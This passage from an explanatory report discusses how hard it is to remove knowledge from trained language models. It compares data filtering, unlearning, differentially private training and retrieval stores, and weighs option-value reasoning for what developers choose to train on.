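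The three token counts therefore measure different things. The 0.1 million figure isn't evidence that filtered knowledge returns quickly, nor does the 305 million figure guarantee that it stays away. Comparisons within a study are more reliable, because every model faces the same test. Filtering outlasted unlearning in all three studies, by a margin that depends on the test. In the masking study, filtering lasted about seven times as long as RMU. Rathi and Radford found a ratio between 1.5 and 13, depending on the kind of filter, and O'Brien and colleagues found a more than tenfold advantage over safeguards added after training.

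To compare the absolute figures, researchers would have to retrain filtered models of several sizes on the same text, tune the learning rate for each, and measure both loss and performance on questions. The amount of retraining needed to restore the knowledge would still be finite, because anyone with the weights and enough good text can teach a filtered model the subject.

### Limiting the influence of every document

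All these methods require the developer to know what to look for. Nobody filtering for medicine or weapons would notice a single web page with Marsh's diagnosis, and searching for her name would help only if she had asked before training began. Differentially private training doesn't require the developer to identify sensitive documents, because it limits how much each piece of training text can influence the model.

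In ordinary training, the software averages the gradients of all the texts in a batch, and an unusual text can pull the weights strongly in its own direction. The private version calculates a separate gradient for each text and shrinks any that exceeds a fixed size. It then adds random noise to the total, enough to hide whether any one text was in the batch. The guarantee compares two training runs, one with a given text and one without it. For any result the developer might get:

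chance with the text ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × chance without the text + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights that Google released in 2025, has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. Its unit of protection is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a long document may count as several units.

Since e<sup>2</sup> is about 7.4, including Marsh's page can make any result at most about 7.4 times as likely. If training without the page has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a model that names epilepsy as her most likely illness, training with it has at most about a 7.4 in 1,000 chance. This is weaker than the never-stored standard, but the limit is proven and applies to every page in the training data, including those nobody knew to be sensitive.

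The limit loosens quickly when a fact is repeated. If Marsh's diagnosis appears in three sequences, for example on the clinic's page, in her sister's blog and in the newspaper, the factor becomes e<sup>6</sup>, or about 400. The chance in the example could then be as high as 40 per cent. With ten sequences, the guarantee no longer limits the chance at all. These are upper limits, so the model may still not learn the diagnosis.

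Private training is meant to work this way, because a model has to learn what many documents have in common. The noise and the limit on gradients already make training less efficient, and much stronger protection would further reduce the model's general ability.

The method therefore suits a private fact on one obscure page, which a subject filter would almost certainly miss. It does little about hazardous knowledge that appears in many textbooks and papers, or about a popular song whose lyrics are on hundreds of websites. For those, the developer still has to find the documents and leave them out of training.

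## Deciding what a model should be trained on when removal is unreliable

A developer usually has to choose its training data before anyone asks it to remove something. Suppose a group of hospitals offers a developer its patients' letters. The developer can train a model on them, or keep them in a document store that the model searches when it needs them. The case for the store has three premises:

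1. Removing information from weights is unreliable or expensive.
2. A reason to remove it may appear only after training.
3. A model can often retrieve the same information from a store, where the developer can delete it.

If these hold, the developer benefits from waiting. It can still train on the letters later, when it knows more about the risks, but it can't easily remove them from a model it has already trained.

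### Why waiting has a value of its own

Economists first worked out this reasoning for land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can justify restricting the activity that causes it. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model with an owner who can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and the owner learns what the land will be worth in the second period only after making the first choice, but before making the second.

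Let P be the second-period value of the land if preserved, and D its value if developed. An owner who preserves the land now can later pick whichever is higher. On average this is at least as good as picking the option with the higher average in advance:

E[max(P, D)] ≥ max(E[P], E[D])

Here E means the average over all possible outcomes. Suppose D is 4, and P is equally likely to be 10 or 0. An owner who learns P before choosing gets 10 or 4, an average of 7. An owner who has to choose without knowing P can expect at most 5. The difference of 2 is the value of the information, and only an owner who has kept the land undeveloped can use it. This holds even if the owner doesn't dislike risk, but OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved.

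Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved this for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that grow in proportion to the investment. Developers often choose an amount instead, such as how strictly to filter. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, discuss cases where expecting to learn more later justifies investing more at the start, but argue that real exceptions are probably rare. Training might include some exceptions, because a model that has learned basic medicine may make better use of medical papers it retrieves later.

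### A worked example

Suppose that training a model on the letters provides 3 more units of benefit over the period than retrieving them. Removing them from the model later would lose 40 units, while deleting them from the store would lose almost none.

| Chance of needing removal | Expected cost of removal | Net advantage of training |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 1 |
| 7.5% | 3 | 0 |
| 10% | 4 | −1 |

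Retrieval is better at a 10 per cent risk, and training is better at 5 per cent. But this comparison treats retrieval as permanent, so it leaves out the value of waiting. Suppose the developer will train a new model halfway through the period, and will know by then whether it has to remove the letters. Retrieving them until then gives up 1.5 units. At a 5 per cent risk, there is a 95 per cent chance that no problem appears and the developer can train on the letters, gaining the other 1.5. Waiting is therefore worth 0.95 × 1.5 = 1.425 units, compared with 1 for training immediately. The break-even risk falls from 7.5 to about 3.9 per cent.

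If the problem can surface only after the developer has trained the second model, waiting gives up 1.5 units and avoids no risk. Training at that point would be worth 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 units.

A developer can only guess at all these numbers, and the guesses probably affect the decision more than option value does. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value affected the decision much less than ordinary estimates of the forest's value did.

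The risk also depends on how many people the data covers. If each patient independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of requesting removal, the chance of at least one request is 9.5 per cent for 100 patients and 63 per cent for 1,000. A large collection of private letters can therefore exceed the break-even risk even if hardly anyone in it requests removal.

### Hosted models and published weights

A removal cost of 40 units may be an overestimate for a model that stays on the developer's servers. Leading developers replace their models every few months and can leave the letters out of the next one at little extra cost. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that this model, released in the EU on 3 September 2026, is not a modification of an earlier one. If waiting for the next model reduced the removal cost to 10 units, the simple break-even risk would rise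 to 30 per cent.

However, a new version of a model isn't always trained from scratch. OpenAI's summary also covers later releases in GPT-6 Astra's lifecycle, which suggests that those releases may build on the same training. Information can also pass from older models to newer ones through text the older models generate. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on text generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

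A developer can at least switch off a hosted model. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June 2026, days after their launch, following a US export-control directive. But O'Brien and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's warning that there is no way to roll back every copy of a model once the public can download it. With published weights, the loss from a mistake is therefore whatever harm the information goes on to cause. If that were 400 units, training would be worthwhile only at a risk below 0.75 per cent.

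Publishing a model's weights is therefore a separate, irreversible decision that a developer can delay. The developer could host the model for a year and publish the weights only if it finds no problems that would require removing information.

### What retrieval can and cannot replace

What the model needs to learn determines whether training is worth 3 units more than retrieval or 30. Singh, Yu and colleagues (*To Memorize or to Retrieve*, 2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, and let them search document stores of various sizes. A store with one token per weight typically provided 91 per cent of the largest improvement they measured, so a fairly small store may be enough.

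Retrieving documents the models had already trained on also helped. In the larger models, it gave 72 to 92 per cent of the improvement that retrieving new documents gave, so a developer that trains on a document may still want it in the retrieval store. But training is still necessary. On most of the multiple-choice tests, retrieval improved accuracy more in larger models and in those with more training, probably because they were better at using the retrieved text.

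Skills are harder to retrieve than facts. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) gave a model a store of reasoning procedures to retrieve from. This improved results in competition mathematics and programming, even though the model had probably trained on similar material. But the overall results were mixed, and the researchers concluded that fine-tuning is a strong way to learn from such a collection.

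The developer may not need the disputed documents, because a model can learn the same skill from other sources. It can learn to draft a clinic letter from letters about invented patients, which don't contain Elena Marsh's diagnosis. *HRM-Text* (2026) offers some evidence that skills can be separated from facts. It describes a compact model that does well in mathematics without the broad factual memorisation of models trained on trillions of tokens.

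### Models that look facts up

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) built this separation into pretraining in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. They had a language model mark facts in Wikipedia and copy them into a database, where an entry might link "Napoleon" and "birthplace" to "Ajaccio". They then trained the main model to write a database query at that point in the text, but not to predict the answer, which was excluded from the loss. To state the fact, the finished model sends the query and adds the result to its text.

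The model has 382 million weights and scored 31.9 for the factual accuracy of its biographies. An ordinary model of the same size scored 14.0, and a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights scored 34.0. Zhao and colleagues then deleted the TOFU authors' database entries to make the model forget them. A statistical test could not distinguish its answers from those of a model that had never learned about the authors, and the model's other abilities were unaffected.

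*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written queries with vectors taken from the model's internal activations, which made it possible to store ordinary phrases as well as facts that fit a fixed pattern. Its largest store has about 2.2 billion entries, and each one records its source document, so an operator can find everything that came from a particular page. The table compares models with 360 million weights, trained on the same web text. Higher scores are better.

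| Model | Difficult factual questions | Questions about obscure subjects | Completing factual statements | Accuracy of biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1.3 | 18.9 | 50.5 | 11.9 |
| Co-LMLM with its store | 21.7 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Co-LMLM without its store | 0.5 | 17.3 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

Feldman and colleagues point out that the score of 21.7 is higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. This is like comparing an open-book exam with a closed-book one, because the test is meant to measure what a model knows from its weights.

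They also take the drop in scores without the store as evidence that the facts have moved out of the weights, but this evidence is mixed. Without its store, Co-LMLM did almost as well as the ordinary model on obscure subjects and better on biographies. Both models may have been guessing on the obscure subjects, and Co-LMLM may have made vaguer claims in its biographies, but the scores alone can't rule out that some facts reached the weights.

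Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested this more directly in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*. They deleted facts from Zhao and colleagues' database and 12 of their own, then asked the model about them in 12,228 trials. With the database switched off, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11 per cent of the time. The trials measured only answers to prompts, so a relearning test might still find more in the weights.

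With the database switched on, the model could still recover some deleted answers from other entries. Deleting the entry for the capital of the United States may leave one that gives Washington, D.C. as the government's seat. After deletion, the model's accuracy fell from about 46 per cent to 0.7 per cent with Zhao and colleagues' database, but only from about 33 per cent to 13.6 per cent with databases that Raeesi and Roed had filled with such near-duplicates. This is the same semantic gap as in the staff table, but here an operator can read the entries and delete the ones that reveal the answer.

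The same design makes facts easy to correct. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) changed the facts behind up to 356 questions, and the model used the new versions in multi-step reasoning without being retrained. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) also keeps changeable facts in an external store. *KARLA* (2026) is designed for organisations that already have a database, and might suit the clinic.

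No one has yet shown that these designs work at the scale of leading models. They also depend on marking every sensitive fact before training. If the software marks "epilepsy" but misses "Ms Marsh should not drive", the model trains on the second phrase as usual. Even a marked fact can affect the weights slightly, because the model uses it as context when learning to predict the words that follow.

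### The costs of leaving knowledge out

Most people who ask about a sensitive subject have a legitimate reason. Rathi and Radford gave their models common health questions from the public and used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge the answers. Models trained with medical tokens filtered out were about a tenth as likely to answer correctly as the unfiltered model. A developer who filtered a general assistant's training data this way would have to supply the missing medical knowledge through retrieval or accept much worse answers.

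A model may also need to know about a danger to recognise it. In earlier studies that Rathi and Radford cite, models that had seen a smaller amount of toxic text were harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests. Rathi and Radford's own filtered models were easier to train to refuse medical questions, so the problem doesn't affect every subject. The operator of a hosted service can use a separate model, trained on the hazardous material, to check requests.

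Delay can cause permanent losses too. The OECD makes this point about climate policy, where waiting for better science avoids wasted spending but allows more warming. If a model misses a patient's diagnosis because it wasn't trained on certain medical data, adding the data a year later doesn't help that patient.

Still, adding missing information to a model is usually easier than removing what it has learned. A developer that has left out too much can put the missing text in a prompt, train an adapter on it, or include it in the next model's training data. This makes filtering flexible but also weakens it as a safeguard, because anyone who has the weights and the missing text can add the information too.

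### Five kinds of information

The balance between training and retrieval differs from one kind of information to another.

| Information | What training adds to retrieval | What happens if it was a mistake | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private personal data | Very little | Each person may ask for removal | Retrieve it with access controls |
| Copyrighted works | Language, style and ideas | Payment can often settle the claim | Train on licensed or lawfully usable copies |
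| Hazardous science | Ability in related research | Nobody can undo the misuse | Leave it out of published weights |
| Trade secrets | Little that other users should have | Disclosure can end the secrecy | Keep it in the owner's store or adapter |
| Fast-changing facts | Very little | The answer is out of date | Retrieve the current version |

The argument for leaving information out of training is strongest for personal data. Marsh's diagnosis is useful to almost nobody but her clinic, which can look it up. Getting it removed from a general model would also be difficult. Anthropic warns that people's rights over its training data are limited and that acting on their requests can be complex.

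The argument for keeping material in a retrieval store instead of training on it is weaker for copyrighted works. A model can't learn to write well by looking up one novel at a time, and a developer can reduce the legal risk in advance by buying a licence. Copying a retrieved song into an answer may also infringe copyright. The developer could train on many licensed works, limit how often each one appears in the training data, and retrieve exact quotations from a store.

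Whether to train a model on hazardous science depends most on who will have the weights. A developer that hosts its model can keep the material in a restricted library instead. A developer that publishes the weights can't control who uses them, so it has more reason to leave the material out of training. Excluding a subject makes less sense if the same instructions are widely available in textbooks.

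A trade secret can lose its value after a single disclosure, so removing it from the weights afterwards may come too late. The risk depends partly on which service an employee uses. Since September 2025, Anthropic has been able to train on conversations from its consumer services unless users opt out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Business and API customers are exempt, according to Dataconomy. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an online profile of OpenAI's model, states that OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in.

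A developer will almost certainly need to correct fast-changing facts, but it rarely needs to erase the old versions. It can usually put the new fact in the prompt. For example, Anthropic's standing instructions for Claude Opus 5, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, include a notice about the suspension of Claude Fable 5. The suspension happened after the model's training data ended, so the notice is the model's only source of information about it.

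### What developers say they leave out

OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra gives an unusually detailed list of exclusions, although it describes methods more than results. The company trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and lists these measures:

- **Opt-outs.** Its crawler follows robots.txt instructions against using a site for training, and OpenAI also applies such instructions to web datasets from other sources where they are available.
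- **Restricted pages.** The crawler is not designed to get round paywalls or to open password-protected pages.
- **Pirate sites.** OpenAI uses a US government list of notorious piracy markets as one signal for excluding websites.
- **Personal data.** Filters reduce the amount of personal information, but OpenAI doesn't claim that they remove all of it.
- **Illegal content.** Screening may include keyword rules, comparison with known files, and classifiers.

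OpenAI also mentions "safety filtering" but doesn't name the subjects it covers, so a reader can't tell from the summary whether OpenAI removed papers on dangerous viruses, for example, or only violent and abusive material. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic lists deduplication and classification among its filtering methods and says its crawler follows normal robots.txt practice. Rathi and Radford cite earlier documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta as evidence that most leading developers do at least basic safety filtering.

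OpenAI's more specific exclusions mostly concern legal objections that it could identify before training. A publisher that changes its robots.txt file in December 2026 can affect future crawls, but not GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained earlier. The EU's disclosure form also focuses on legal issues. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the form covers copyright and the removal of illegal content, and developers may volunteer more. Most hazardous science is legal to publish, so a developer can complete the form without disclosing whether its model learned any.
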